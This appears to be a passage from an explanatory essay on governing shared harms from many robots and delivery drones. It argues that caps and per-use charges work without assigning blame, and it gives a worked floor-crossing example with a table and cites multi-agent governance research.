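A warehouse owner can track every robot in the building and change all their plans. Amazon and Wing would have to send their drones' routes over the Texas suburbs to a shared program and let it change how the drones behave. Each company would also want to influence how the program calculates blame. The rule that tasks come first would let a company protect its deliveries by setting a low limit on delay.

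Without shared records, blame can only be based on what might have happened. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) gives the example of ten marksmen, only one of whom fires the fatal shot. If nobody knows which one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. By the same reasoning, if ten fleets had no flight records, a careful operator would receive as much blame as a careless one.

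Blame is also harder to assign when damage appears late. The seabed trial of 2022 took years to produce results, and in that time a company could have replaced its robots and their software. To divide the blame, investigators would need records of what every machine did and a model linking those actions to the loss of animals. SafeDiSTL can handle delay within a simulated run, but only because the simulation already contains such a model.

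Someone also has to measure the joint penalty. RECON assumes that its central program has a model of the harm, either from the designers or from human feedback. If the designers know that the floor fails above eight crossings, they could instead limit the robots to eight.

### Caps and charges that need no blame

A shared cap limits total use, regardless of which robots make the crossings. A per-use fee charges each robot's owner the same amount per crossing and lets the owner decide whether the trip is worth it. Both methods need a reliable count of crossings, but neither requires knowing which robot damaged the floor.

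Suppose going around the floor would delay the first of the ten robots by 1 second, the second by 2 seconds, and so on up to 10 seconds for the tenth. The best solution is for the two robots with the shortest detours to go around, for a total delay of 3 seconds. The charges in the table are in seconds of robot time.

| Rule | Robots crossing | Does the floor hold? | Time lost to detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
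| No rule | 10 | No | 0 s |
| Cap of 8, permits given out at random | 8 | Yes | 11 s on average |
| Cap of 8, owners trade permits | 8 | Yes | 3 s |
| Charge of 1.5 s | 9 | No | 1 s |
| Charge of 2.5 s | 8 | Yes | 3 s |
| Charge of 5.5 s | 5 | Yes | 15 s |

A well-chosen charge gives the same result as a cap with trading, but to set it, the regulator has to know roughly how much the detours cost. If the charge is too low, the floor fails. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes more generally that a corrective tax based on too low an estimate of the harm leaves part of that harm unpriced.

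*Optimal policies for environmental assets under spatial heterogeneity and global awareness* (2025) refers to an established rule in economics for choosing between a charge and a cap under uncertainty. Broadly, a cap is safer when harm rises steeply past some point, as it does on the floor. A charge is better when each trip does about the same harm, because the regulator can set the charge equal to that harm without guessing how many trips are worthwhile.

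There is some evidence that simple charges and payments can influence learning software. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) models a learner whose actions affect someone else's reward and the future state of their shared environment. In simulations, even coarse payments could correct the learner's inefficient behaviour.

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that charging simulated agents for expected harm lowered their payoffs without making their interactions safer. Raising a tax on every transaction from 0% to 30% sharply reduced welfare, while harm rose slightly. A charge can help only if the robot has a less harmful option and its software weighs the charge when choosing what to do.

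For delivery drones, a regulator could set a daily limit on flights over each street and count every company's drones using the identification signals they already broadcast. This would cover the combined traffic that the FAA's separate reviews of each operator leave out. Companies would need to know only how much of the limit remained, not each other's routes or customers. The regulator could also auction flight permits, or charge more per flight as the day's total grew.

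Counting every use equally would be unfair where some machines do much more damage than others. A road authority could instead count units of estimated wear, so that a heavily loaded axle uses up more of the limit than a light one. It would need to estimate the damage from each type of machine, but not investigate each rut.

Working out which robot caused the damage is more useful when one owner controls all the robots and the harm depends on particular combinations, such as two large shelves in one corridor. Even then, the owner may not need to know. Waymo owned all the cars that honked at each other in its San Francisco car park, so it could stop the noise without deciding which car was to blame.
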